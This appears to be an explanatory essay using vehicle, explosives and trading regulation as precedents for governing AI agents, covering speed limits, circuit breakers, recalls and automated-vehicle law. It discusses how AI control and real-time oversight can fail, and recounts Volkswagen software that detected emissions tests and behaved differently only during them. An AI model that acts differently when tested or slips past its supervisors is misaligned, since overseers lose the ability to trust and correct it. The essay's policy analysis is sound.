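# Vehicles, explosives and high-frequency trading as precedents for regulating advanced AI

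## What is the argument from things that already outpace us?

Vehicles, explosives and high-frequency trading can all do harm faster than a person can notice a problem and respond. (High-frequency trading is automated trading that depends on placing and cancelling orders within milliseconds or microseconds.) Governments regulate all three. Drivers need licences, and cars have to meet design standards. Explosives laws limit how much a site may store and how close it may be to people. Trading firms have to run automatic checks on their orders before an exchange receives them.

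Advanced AI raises a similar worry. Developers now build AI agents, which use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step, so a supervisor may learn what an agent did only when it has finished. Some writers reply that societies already live with things that outpace them, acting or doing harm before anyone can step in. Others go further and treat the older rules for those things as models for regulating AI.

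### Premises and conclusions

Put together, the case looks like this:

1. Some things outpace people. Vehicles, explosives and trading programs all do.
2. Societies govern these things anyway, through rules that people write and enforce, and keep the harm to a level that most of them accept.
3. So a thing that outpaces people is not ungovernable for that reason alone.
4. Advanced AI resembles these things in whatever respects made their rules work.
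5. So the rules for vehicles, explosives and trading are blueprints for governing AI.

The weak conclusion, (3), needs only one good case to establish it. If trading firms alone turned out to be tolerably well governed, that would show that something can be too fast for people without being beyond control. But AI could still be ungovernable for some reason other than speed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists several candidates: developers intend these systems to match or exceed human intellect, software can be copied without limit, and the systems improve quickly. The same paper gives a usable sense of "govern", which is to set rules, enforce them, settle disputes about them and hold people to account for breaking them. Premise 2 needs a sense like this, which doesn't require absolute control, because no traffic code has ever prevented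 every crash.

The strong conclusion is (5), and it needs premise 4, which is where most of the disagreement lies.

This argument combines claims from several writers, none of whom makes all of it. None of them uses explosives as an example either, but they are included here as the clearest case of a process that nobody can interrupt once it starts. *Elements Of Legislation For Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) comes closest to covering both vehicles and trading. It considers whether an autonomous system is like a car, which can share a public road, or more like a train or plane, which needs its own infrastructure. Trains and planes are faster and more powerful than cars but several times safer, which the paper attributes to railways, stations, airports and air corridors. It describes high-frequency trading as partly following the same principle of separate infrastructure, and proposes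 extending that principle to other autonomous AI. However, railways also differ from private cars in having professional crews and strict maintenance, so infrastructure may explain less of the difference in safety than the paper suggests.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, makes a narrower version of the blueprint claim. Trading rules in the United States and the European Union require risk limits before each trade, kill switches (functions that stop a system at once), surveillance for manipulation and thorough records. The survey concludes that AI trading agents should have explicit risk budgets, independent monitoring and traces that an investigator can follow. Premise 4 is most likely to hold here, because the agent sends the same kinds of order to the same markets as the programs it replaces.

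Even this point is disputed. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) calls the existing trading rules an inadequate foundation for autonomous systems, partly because they refer to decisions by "persons" or "firms", and it is unclear how that wording applies when an agent makes a consequential choice that no person approved. A paper summarized on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) found the EU's AI Act more detailed than the EU's algorithmic trading rules on risk management, data, documentation, transparency and human oversight. If that is right, trading law should also borrow from AI law.

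The Substack writer meelod, in *Useful Is Not Governable*, accepts something like the weak conclusion but not the strong one. Finance kept its electronic markets and built controls around them, which is encouraging, but meelod writes that finance is "not a master template". A trading program buys and sells, so a position limit has a clear meaning, whereas an agent may write code, send messages and spend money, and each needs a different limit. It is also harder to check whether an agent used its tools correctly in pursuit of the wrong goal than to check whether a program bought too much. And an agent can change after approval, when a vendor updates the underlying model or someone connects a new tool. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues similarly that if AI gains the capabilities many in the industry expect, it will need "qualitatively different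 governance approaches" from the major technologies of the past half-century, which include computerised trading.

### Three ways to be too fast

A person takes about a quarter of a second to respond to a signal they are waiting for, and about 1.5 seconds to respond to a surprise on the road. Vehicles, explosives and trading programs outpace these reactions in different ways.

A moving car travels some distance before its driver can react. At 100 kilometres an hour it covers 27.8 metres every second, so it goes about 7 metres before an alert driver starts to brake and about 42 metres before a surprised one does. After that delay, the driver can still brake or steer.

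An explosive releases its energy too quickly for anyone to intervene. The detonation wave in TNT travels at roughly 7,000 metres per second, so it crosses a metre in about a seventh of a millisecond. Even a quick human reaction takes some 1,750 times as long.

Trading programs can make decisions faster than people can. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a 2018 paper on the effects of faster computing, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg records that delays in automated trading fell from seconds around 2000 to milliseconds by 2010, when a share could change hands in under 10 milliseconds. Two programs competing for the same price can therefore finish in a hundredth of a second or less, at least 25 times faster than an alert person could react. Even smaller differences in speed decide which program gets the price. In *Move Fast and Break Things* (2020), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman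 describes a Chicago company that spent $300 million on a fibre-optic cable to New Jersey to save three milliseconds.

These differences affect what a regulator can know beforehand. A given charge of TNT behaves much the same way every time, so an engineer can work out a safe distance from it. A trading program responds to other programs, so the outcome depends on how they all interact. Sandberg treats this as a separate route to loss of control, in which the system as a whole doesn't work as intended even though every part does.

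AI agents fit none of these patterns neatly. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found that TradingAgents, an academic trading system that runs on language models, took over four minutes to reach a decision, long enough for a person to notice, decide and intervene several times. The system is also orders of magnitude slower than a circuit breaker, which automatically pauses trading after a set price move. It is therefore too slow for the market it trades in, and that is dangerous. In simulations with 400 agents, crashes that the agents caused and amplified disappeared for all three models tested once the agents had a fast path for responding and hard limits on what they could do.

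That is one prototype, and other agents may act much faster. Still, it suggests that an AI agent's speed should be compared with the time a person needs to understand its actions, rather than the time a person needs to react. A supervisor who can easily press a button within four minutes may need far longer to work out whether a proposed change to a large body of software is safe. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) consider real-time oversight of the changes that language models make to code not meaningful, because even the people actively developing the software often do not understand what a change will do. On this view, an agent that seems slow can still outpace its supervisor.

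### Rules before, during and after

Rules can act at three points. Advance rules, such as licences, design standards and limits on quantity, apply before anything goes wrong. Concurrent rules apply while the event is under way, as when an exchange suspends trading in a falling share. After-the-fact rules include compensation, fines, prosecution and the duty to report accidents. Manheim and Homewood divide the supervision of AI similarly. They reserve "control" for operational measures taken before or during the event to prevent failure, and use "oversight" mainly for later review and policy decisions.

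Speed undermines concurrent rules more than other kinds. No person can apply a rule during an event that lasts less than a quarter of a second, so only a device can. A car airbag's control unit, for example, reads its sensors and determines whether to fire the airbag within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. Sandberg notes that dedicated electronics could do this by the early 1970s. Engineers chose how violent a jolt should set off the airbag years before the crash, so an automatic concurrent rule is largely an advance rule with a delayed effect.

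Rules applied after the fact cope better with fast systems, because courts don't have to match the system's speed. They give managers a reason to reduce risk beforehand, help prevent repeats, and warn other firms. But they depend on someone detecting the failure and being able to repair it. Manheim and Homewood point out that a bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment. No similar remedy exists for an explosion. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) credits the legal scholars Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski with the corresponding argument about AI, that regulating in advance lets society collectively shape the design of systems and perhaps prevent harms, whereas litigation mostly compensates people after they are harmed.

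Control therefore depends on rules set in advance and on automatic devices. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injector, which works too quickly for human oversight, so engineers build limits into it. They add that this kind of control can be harder to get right than having a person review each output, but may still be the only option.

It also requires that whoever writes the limits can say beforehand what the system may do in every situation that matters. Control theory, the engineering discipline behind such devices, requires a known system and enough feedback from it. Manheim and Homewood conclude that designing adequate controls will be impossible, at least with present methods, where the context shifts or nothing bounds the scope of action. An injector meets the requirement for limits set in advance, but a general-purpose agent with access to email, payments and code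 does not obviously do so. This seems to be the best reason for doubting premise 4.

One common response is to keep a human in the loop by requiring a person to approve each action before it happens. This cannot work for trading programs and fuel injectors, which act faster than a person can approve. It can also fail when there is plenty of time. Manheim and Homewood describe cases where a person's job is to approve a result the computer has already produced, in a process that was not designed to use human judgement, which leaves only a "veneer of human oversight". They do not dismiss the idea, but they expect anyone relying on it to show that the reviewer understands the decision, is paying attention and has enough time to refuse. meelod makes the same point with the example of a tired employee who clicks "approve" because the queue is long and the system is usually right.

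Sandberg observes that as drones get faster, the pilot in the loop becomes the slowest component and limits performance the most. The pilot then takes the blame both for being slow and for any morally questionable strike, although acting responsibly takes time. This gives organisations a constant incentive to shorten the pilot's review or drop it.

### Slowing the machines, or speeding up the rules

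Chesterman treats speed as a legal problem in its own right. He thinks much of what people attribute to machine intelligence is just fast processing. That speed can make a law ineffective even when people are doing nothing new. Trading shares and comparing prices, for example, were lawful long before computers. He identifies three ways speed frustrates regulation, each in a different field of law.

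Harm can become impossible to contain. Information crosses borders almost instantly, but legal authority mostly stops at them, so a court can order one website to remove a defamatory or pirated file while copies remain elsewhere. A ban may even draw attention to the material. This problem predates AI, but AI adds automatically generated text and faked video to the material regulators have to track down.

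His example of harm that can become unstoppable is high-frequency trading, where a sequence of automated decisions can go wrong before people can halt it. Exchanges introduced circuit breakers after the 1987 crash to give frightened investors time to think, but he remarks that algorithms don't generally suffer from a lack of rational calculation. He is more persuaded by disclosure. Germany requires traders to flag every order that an algorithm generates and to identify the algorithm, and he suggests that regulation could not begin without such information.

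Harm can also become undetectable. In price-fixing cases, investigators have traditionally looked for an agreement between firms. But if two sellers use programs that instantly match each other's prices, neither gains by cutting its price, and both programs may settle on a higher one without the firms communicating. Customers would then pay more, but investigators would find no agreement to prosecute.

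Strictly speaking, only the trading case involves machines outpacing people. A regulator would struggle to prove collusion between programs whose owners never spoke, even with a year to do it. Chesterman also treats the 2010 Flash Crash with caution. US share prices suddenly collapsed and recovered, and prosecutors later charged a human trader whose software had done what he asked of it.

One way to regulate fast AI systems is to slow them down, by keeping data within borders, adding artificial delays to trading, or putting a time lag on price changes. Chesterman grants that this may be the only way to keep using rules built for humans and a human timescale. But he objects that it risks destroying what makes the systems valuable, and that it is "unsustainable" because nobody should expect processing power to stop growing soon. He concludes that new rules and new institutions will be necessary,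 along with some role for AI itself in investigating breaches and upholding the law. In 2020 he thought circuit breakers and similar brakes "unlikely" to solve all the problems that fast AI creates. In his later book chapter, *Speed* (Chesterman, 2021), he wrote that they "will not".

Others disagree about how much regulation should slow a technology down. Fair Observer's *The Millisecond Meridian* (2026) argues that regulators should put friction back into financial markets until trading is slow enough for institutions to follow. AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* cites early car laws as a warning. It argues that making cars travel slowly behind a man with a flag delayed the gains from faster travel and gave the public a false sense of security, because people who relied on the flag had no need to learn how to behave around cars.

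The objection from sustainability looks weaker than the objection from value. Sandberg agrees that computing can still improve a great deal. Even a pessimistic curve, fitted to data published in 2006, implies at least a 100,000-fold improvement in operations per second per dollar, with 95 per cent probability. He also thinks it unlikely that anyone can control the growth of technology in general. Yet he sees no difficulty in governments mandating particular speeds, such as a delay on a stock exchange. If every order must pass through one point, it can be held there for a few milliseconds without slowing the world's processors. The growth of computing power is therefore a much weaker objection to slowing machines at such a point, provided that one exists, than to slowing them everywhere.

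The alternative is to make the rules faster. A controller can hold a system steady if it keeps pace with it, even as both speed up. Sandberg describes circuit breakers as governance that has been automated and accelerated within a small domain. Their value depends on the trigger, since a poor one will halt trading for no reason or miss the events that matter. In his example, a breaker watches price and volume, but the real warning is a subtle change in how different shares move together. A breaker may miss anything its designers did not describe. People still need as long as before to choose a better trigger or decide what counts as harm in a situation that no policy yet covers.

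## How does the law handle vehicles too fast for human reactions?

Britain first tried to keep motor vehicles to walking pace. The Locomotives Act 1865 limited them to four miles an hour on public roads in the country and two in towns. It also required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag to warn riders, help horses past and signal the driver to stop. Because the vehicle stayed behind someone on foot, people had time to deal with most dangers as they arose.

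Modern traffic law allows vehicles to travel at speeds where drivers will sometimes react too late. It relies on speed limits, tests, design standards, insurance and automatic devices to reduce the harm.

### The red-flag law

The 1865 rules made sense for the vehicles Parliament had in mind, which were mostly steam engines that ploughed and hauled for farmers. The Act let them weigh up to 14 tons and measure up to nine feet across. The petrol car appeared about twenty years later, so AEI is wrong to present the flag as a response to it. AEI argues more usefully that regulators facing an unfamiliar risk tend to substitute one they already know how to manage, in this case the runaway horse. Much of the walker's job was indeed looking after horses.

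The trouble came from the Act's definition, which covered vehicles moved by steam or any other mechanical power. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, Lord Harris said for the government in April 1896 that the courts applied it to everything not moved by a horse or a person's legs. Even a motor tricycle needed three men in attendance. Hansard also records that a year earlier George Shaw Lefevre told the Commons that an Act aimed mainly at traction engines "practically prohibited" light motor carriages. A petrol carriage had just won a trial run from Paris to Bordeaux at 15 miles an hour.

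By then the flag had mostly gone. In 1878 Parliament dropped it in England and shortened the walker's lead to 20 yards, although some counties tried to keep the flag through byelaws. Ministers seem to have been confused about the change. Harris described a man with a flag 40 yards ahead, and Henry Chaplin, the minister in charge of the 1896 bill, described one waving a red flag at 20 yards. The real obstacles were the walking-pace limit and the required crew of three, which both remained in force until 1896.

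The Act plainly kept cars off British roads, but it is hard to say how much it delayed the country's car industry. According to Hansard, Chaplin told the Commons that England was "greatly behind" other countries and that foreigners held the chief patents. But the Act may explain rather little of the industry's late start. Britain also had cheap coal and efficient steam engines, which gave its engineers less reason to develop petrol ones, and its first motor manufacturing group registered in November 1895, while the old law still applied.

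Opponents of the 1896 bill worried mainly about damage to roads, which local ratepayers would have to repair, and about the horse-breeding trade. Henry Hobhouse, who supported reform, wanted a lower weight limit so experiments could begin on a small scale. Anthony Mundella wanted ministers, rather than Parliament, to set details such as speed and wheel width, so the rules could change as the invention developed. Harris had admitted that the government was drafting the bill "in the dark", because nobody in Britain had experience of the vehicles.

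The UK's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* exempted light vehicles from the old restrictions and set a maximum speed of 14 miles an hour, which regulations soon cut to 12. The numerical limit addressed an enforcement problem. The law already banned furious driving, but, as one member pointed out in Hansard, policemen judged it largely by how hard the horse was working, and a speeding car showed no such strain.

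### What a speed limit buys

A car's stopping distance has two parts. During the delay before the driver brakes, the car covers its speed multiplied by the length of the delay. The brakes then remove the remaining speed, over a distance that grows with the square of the speed:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, t is the delay and a is the deceleration. The table uses a surprised driver's delay of 1.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which a modern car can achieve on a dry road.

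| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mph (the 1865 limit) | 2.7 m | 0.2 m | 2.9 m |
| 50 km/h | 20.8 m | 13.8 m | 34.6 m |
| 100 km/h | 41.7 m | 55.1 m | 96.8 m |

Doubling a car's speed from 50 to 100 km/h makes its stopping distance 2.8 times as long. Smaller increases matter too. If a child steps out 35 metres ahead, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops just in time. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers 25 metres before its driver brakes and is still moving at about 42 km/h when it reaches the child.

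A speed limit shortens the distance a car covers while the driver reacts, though it does not help the driver react faster. It also makes the crash less violent if the driver still fails to stop.

The United States has twice relaxed its speed limits in ways that let researchers measure the effect. Congress set a national maximum of 55 miles an hour in 1974 to save fuel, and in 1987 it allowed states to raise the limit to 65 on rural interstates. The economists Orley Ashenfelter and Michael Greenstone (2004) found that speeds on those roads rose by about 3.5 per cent and the fatality rate by roughly 35 per cent. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. Such a small increase in speed seems unlikely to account for all the extra deaths, so either something else about the traffic changed or the estimate is too high.

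Congress repealed the national speed limit in 1995. Charles Farmer and colleagues (1999) compared 24 states that quickly raised their interstate limits with seven that did not. Interstate deaths rose by 15 per cent in the first group relative to the second, or 17 per cent after allowing for changes in miles driven. Lee Friedman and colleagues (2009) studied road deaths nationwide to 2005 and attributed a 3.2 per cent rise to the higher limits, or about 12,500 deaths over the decade. The increase was largest on rural interstates, at 9.1 per cent.

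Charles Lave and Patrick Elias (1994) had argued that studies of this kind look at too few roads. They found that after the 1987 change, statewide death rates fell by between 3.4 and 5.1 per cent in the states that adopted the higher limit. They suggested that drivers had moved from dangerous minor roads to the interstates, and that police had moved from the interstates to other roads. This is a fair objection to any study of interstates alone, but a weaker one to the study by Friedman and colleagues, which covered all types of road and still found an increase.

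### Rules for drivers, owners and manufacturers

The Motor Car Act 1903 raised Britain's speed limit to 20 miles an hour and introduced number plates and driving licences to hold drivers to account. At first, getting a licence took little more than paying a fee, and Britain did not make a driving test compulsory until 1935. The test checks drivers in advance, but it shows only that someone could once drive safely for a short time. Courts can also take a licence away after a driving offence.

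Number plates let the police trace a vehicle after it has left. They also make automatic enforcement possible, since a speed camera can photograph the plate of a car that no officer could have stopped. In a Cochrane review of speed cameras, Cecilia Wilson and colleagues (2010) found reductions of 11 to 44 per cent in fatal and serious crashes near the cameras. Every study that measured crashes found a reduction, but the reviewers thought many of the study designs were too weak to show how large the effect was.

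Insurance deals with harm the other rules fail to prevent. Britain's Road Traffic Act 1930 made drivers insure against injuring other people, so that victims could be compensated even if the driver had no money. Insurers also charge risky drivers more, which gives drivers some reason to be careful. The same Act abolished the 20 mph limit for cars. Parliament introduced a 30 mph limit for built-up areas in 1934, a record year for casualties. Traffic was growing quickly, so the lack of a limit can't have been the only cause, but lawmakers were evidently unwilling to leave speed to drivers and insurers.

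In 1966 the United States extended federal regulation from roads to the design of cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now sets standards for equipment such as brakes, belts and airbags. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply and can sell them without NHTSA's prior approval, but NHTSA buys some and tests them. Europe uses type approval, in which a national authority must approve a model before it goes on sale, usually after an independent laboratory has tested a sample.

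Type approval can catch a fault before anyone buys the car, but only if the test reveals it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. European authorities had approved the cars. The EU responded with a 2018 regulation that requires more checks on cars already on sale and allows the European Commission to fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

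Under either system, some defects appear only after sale. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA, notify owners and repair the cars for free. Recalls can be slow. The airbag supplier Takata used a propellant that deteriorated in heat and humidity, causing some airbags to burst and spray metal at occupants. More than two dozen people died in the United States alone. The US recall covered about 67 million airbags and was still incomplete years later, partly because owners did not bring their cars in. A firm can also fail to report a defect it knows about. Some General Motors employees knew about a faulty ignition switch for around a decade before the company recalled the cars in 2014. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

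Crash recorders make that kind of silence harder to keep up. They record data such as speed and braking in the last seconds before an impact, when witnesses are least reliable. US law specifies what a recorder must capture if the manufacturer installs one, while the EU has required one in every new car since July 2024.

Automatic emergency braking reduces the delay before a car starts to brake. If the car's sensors and software begin braking in 0.3 seconds, where a driver would take 1.5, the stopping distance at 50 km/h falls from about 35 metres to 18. At 100 km/h it falls from 97 metres to 63, a smaller percentage reduction because braking distance makes up more of the total. Jessica Cicchino (2017), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared US cars with and without the system and found that automatic braking combined with a collision warning cut front-to-rear crashes by about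 half. A warning alone cut them by 27 per cent, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from not waiting for the driver.

Consumer Reports estimates that automatic braking, pedestrian detection and warnings for lane departure and blind spots would together prevent 11,800 US deaths if every vehicle had them, according to Automotive Fleet. The EU has required automatic braking in all new cars since July 2024. NHTSA adopted a similar rule in 2024, to take effect in 2029, and carmakers challenged it in court.

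The EU also requires speed assistance, which detects the local limit from signs or maps and warns the driver who exceeds it. The driver can override it or switch it off for the journey. Engineers could build a car that could not exceed the limit, which would be the nearest modern equivalent of the man on foot, but lawmakers have so far left the decision to the driver.

### How much of the improvement is due to the rules?

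US road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to 1.26 in 2023, a drop of 77 per cent. The rate had been falling for decades before the 1966 law, so this drop does not show that the law worked.

According to NHTSA figures reported in the magazine Safety+Health, the death rate of people inside cars and light trucks fell by 81 per cent between 1960 and 2012. NHTSA also estimates that the average vehicle on the road in 2012 carried a 56 per cent lower risk of death for its occupants than one from the late 1950s. Safer vehicles alone would therefore have cut the death rate to 44 per cent of its old level, and other factors must have cut the remainder by more than half to reach 19 per cent. Better roads, better emergency medicine and less drunk driving are the obvious candidates. Safer vehicles thus account for roughly half the improvement, and the law did not require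 all of the changes that made them safer.

In the Federal Register's *Technical Report* (2015), NHTSA estimated that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Its model used actual deaths and earlier studies of how well each device worked to calculate how many more people would have died without the devices. The annual figure rose from 115 in 1960, when few people wore lap belts, to 27,621 in 2012, when 86 per cent of people wore belts. The total includes lives saved by devices that manufacturers fitted before a standard required them, or that no standard ever required. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives a later figure of more than 860,000 deaths prevented between 1968 and 2019.

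*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) tries to separate the effects of the standards from those of manufacturers' voluntary measures. Over the same 52 years, safety technology cost about $1.05 trillion in 2019 dollars, including the fuel needed to carry its weight. The paper values the benefits at $17.3 trillion. It attributes 56 per cent of the cost and 63 per cent of the net benefit to the standards.

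Much of that benefit is the value NHTSA placed on years and quality of life. Counting only economic losses, such as medical bills, lost work and damaged property, the benefits attributable to the standards come to $2.3 trillion against a cost of $586 billion. That is still a very good return, at just under four to one. However, NHTSA was evaluating its own rules, and nobody can observe what manufacturers would have fitted without them. The cost figure also leaves out campaigns to persuade people to wear seat belts, on which many of the benefits depended.

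A deeper objection to estimates of this kind is that they generally assume people drive the same way in a safer car. The economist Sam Peltzman disputed this in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that drivers balance safety against other things they want, such as arriving sooner, so if a seat belt makes a crash less dangerous, some of them will drive faster or less carefully, putting pedestrians at greater risk.

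To test this, Peltzman built a statistical model of US road deaths from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed and the number of young drivers. He then compared the model's predictions for the years after the standards arrived with actual deaths. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20 per cent higher without the required devices, but Peltzman found no overall reduction. His figures over time suggested that fewer occupants had died, but that more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal crashes had offset the gain. This pattern did not appear when he compared states.

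Leon Robertson (1977) replied that Peltzman had not properly separated vehicles that the standards covered from those they did not, such as motorcycles, whose numbers were rising quickly. Robertson (1981) compared regulated and unregulated vehicles directly and estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. John Graham and Steven Garber (1984) showed that Peltzman's result depended heavily on the mathematical form of his model, and that under reasonable alternatives the standards clearly saved lives. Robert Crandall and Graham (1984) did find some sign that drivers compensate, but too little to cancel the benefit.

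Later work on seat belts reached a similar conclusion. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared US states that passed belt laws at different times to estimate the effect of wider belt use. They found that occupant deaths fell, with no significant increase in deaths among people outside the car. Peltzman was right that a safety estimate should allow for changes in behaviour, but the evidence does not support his claim that these changes cancel the gain.

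Regulation can make a product safer for its buyers and leave other people exposed. People outside the car have still done worse than those inside it, and reckless driving explains little of the difference. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* notes a link between the growing number of SUVs and rising deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. US pedestrian deaths rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,300 in 2023. European type approval has included tests of how a car's front end injures pedestrians since 2005, while NHTSA only proposed a comparable standard in 2024.

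### What carried over when software took the wheel

All these rules assume a human driver. Engineers grade automated driving by level. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over when the system signals. At Level 4, the car needs no human driver within set conditions, such as a mapped city in reasonable weather.

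Recalls carried over best to automated driving. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars because Autopilot, its Level 2 system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla updated the software in most of them over the internet, which avoided the problem in the Takata recall of persuading owners to visit a garage. But four months later, after further crashes, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles because some had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo had to correct the mistake in every car at once, whereas a human driver who makes it may lose their licence.

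Britain needed only a modest change to its insurance law to cover vehicles that drive themselves. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim when an insured vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove that the software was defective.

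Rules for automated driving kept the requirement for crash recorders and extended what must be recorded. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The car must record when the system was driving and when it signalled the person to take over, because otherwise courts and insurers could not tell which of them was in control. The regulation at first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. Countries in Europe and elsewhere apply it through type approval. The UN's vehicle forum has since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving and plans to adopt it in 2026. The United States, which relies on self-certification, does not take part in the agreement under which countries recognise these approvals.

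Some old US equipment standards have become obstacles because they require controls for a human driver even in cars that never have one. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a proposal to drop the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars. Shaw Lefevre described a similar problem in 1895, when lawmakers were also removing rules written for an earlier kind of vehicle.

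### Replacing the licensed driver

The driving test had no obvious replacement for automated cars. In the United States, federal law covers the vehicle and state law covers the driver. An automated car is both, so it is unclear which level of government should test it. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* describes the result as a patchwork in which some states require permits and testing while others forbid driverless vehicles.

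NHTSA's first nationwide measure was a 2021 order requiring manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 assistance. The reports gave the regulator early warning of defects but did not include how many miles each fleet had driven. A company with many reported crashes might therefore have a dangerous system, or just a large fleet that records crashes thoroughly.

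The law also depended on companies telling the truth. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, which its designers had intended as the safe response. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet.

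California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. State officials said the company had not told them about the dragging. Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown them the full video. Cruise's crash reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. The company recalled the software in 950 cars, and in 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA over the reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

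The state could take away a company's permission to drive much as it would a person's, and doing so had far more effect than the fines. But the permit process had not included a test for a case in which pulling over was the dangerous option, and officials could not have learned about that case from the reports alone.

Britain has gone furthest in designing a legal replacement for the driver. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an authorised vehicle to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, a higher standard than the average motorist meets. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how the car drives. While the system is in control, a person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If nobody is in the driving seat, a licensed operator must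 oversee the journey.

The Act also addresses the lack of candour seen in the Cruise case. A company commits an offence if it gives false safety information or withholds relevant information, and its senior managers can be personally liable. Official inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. Most of these provisions still depend on detailed regulations, and the government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Nobody yet knows how strictly officials will interpret "careful and competent".

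A US House panel voted 12 to 11 in February 2026 to advance the SELF DRIVE Act, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. The bill would require national safety standards by September 2027 and replace NHTSA's reporting order with a national database. An early draft required companies to report their miles in commercial service every quarter, providing data needed to calculate crash rates. FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026) reports that the version introduced in February gave companies 30 days to report a crash, up from 20 in the draft, and no longer required them to report a crash solely because there was a police report.

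A House committee approved a separate bill for trucks by 62 to 2 in May. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) describes this committee vote, despite its title. The bill would keep self-certification but require much more of manufacturers than before. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, a manufacturer would have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The case must cover hazards, cybersecurity and specific skills, such as recognising a school bus. A person would still have to be on board when the cargo was hazardous or the passengers were mainly children.

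The American truck bill would give the manufacturer the driver's duties while the system is in control. But it leaves liability to the courts, and expressly neither creates nor limits strict liability, the duty to pay for harm even without negligence. A jury might have to decide after a crash who pays the victim first, which British law settles in advance.

Other rules have continued to develop alongside these bills. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* reported that the administration was drafting requirements for how automated cars behave on the road. That September, the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* promised the first federal standards for the competence of automated vehicles, several years after companies began carrying paying passengers without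 drivers. Chenoweth's *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026) described public wariness and litigation as driverless trucks moved from testing to deployment.

At least one company has an encouraging safety record so far. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless Waymo travel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. The researchers worked for Waymo, but a journal reviewed the paper and the crash reports are public. The result doesn't extend to other companies' systems, or to snow and fast rural roads, where Waymo had driven little.

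Individual crashes are harder to interpret. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under six before the impact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14. If the model is right, the car's faster reaction prevented a worse injury. NHTSA opened an investigation, partly to examine whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school at drop-off time. A careful driver might have slowed down before the child appeared.

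Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. The US rate in the mid-2010s was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, calculated that a fleet would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. The calculation assumes that the driver stays the same throughout, but a company may update its software many times over that distance. Each update changes how every car in the fleet drives, so miles driven with the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

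## How are explosives controlled when no one can intervene?

Once a detonation starts, nothing can stop it, whereas a driver or an automatic brake can still reduce the harm in the last second before a crash. The blast wave travels faster than sound, so it reaches a house 400 feet away in about a third of a second. An earth bank or a strong wall may limit the damage, but only if someone built it beforehand.

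Explosives law therefore relies almost entirely on rules set in advance. Some make an explosion less likely by controlling who can obtain explosives and how they store them. Others limit how many people an explosion can reach, on the assumption that one will happen sooner or later.

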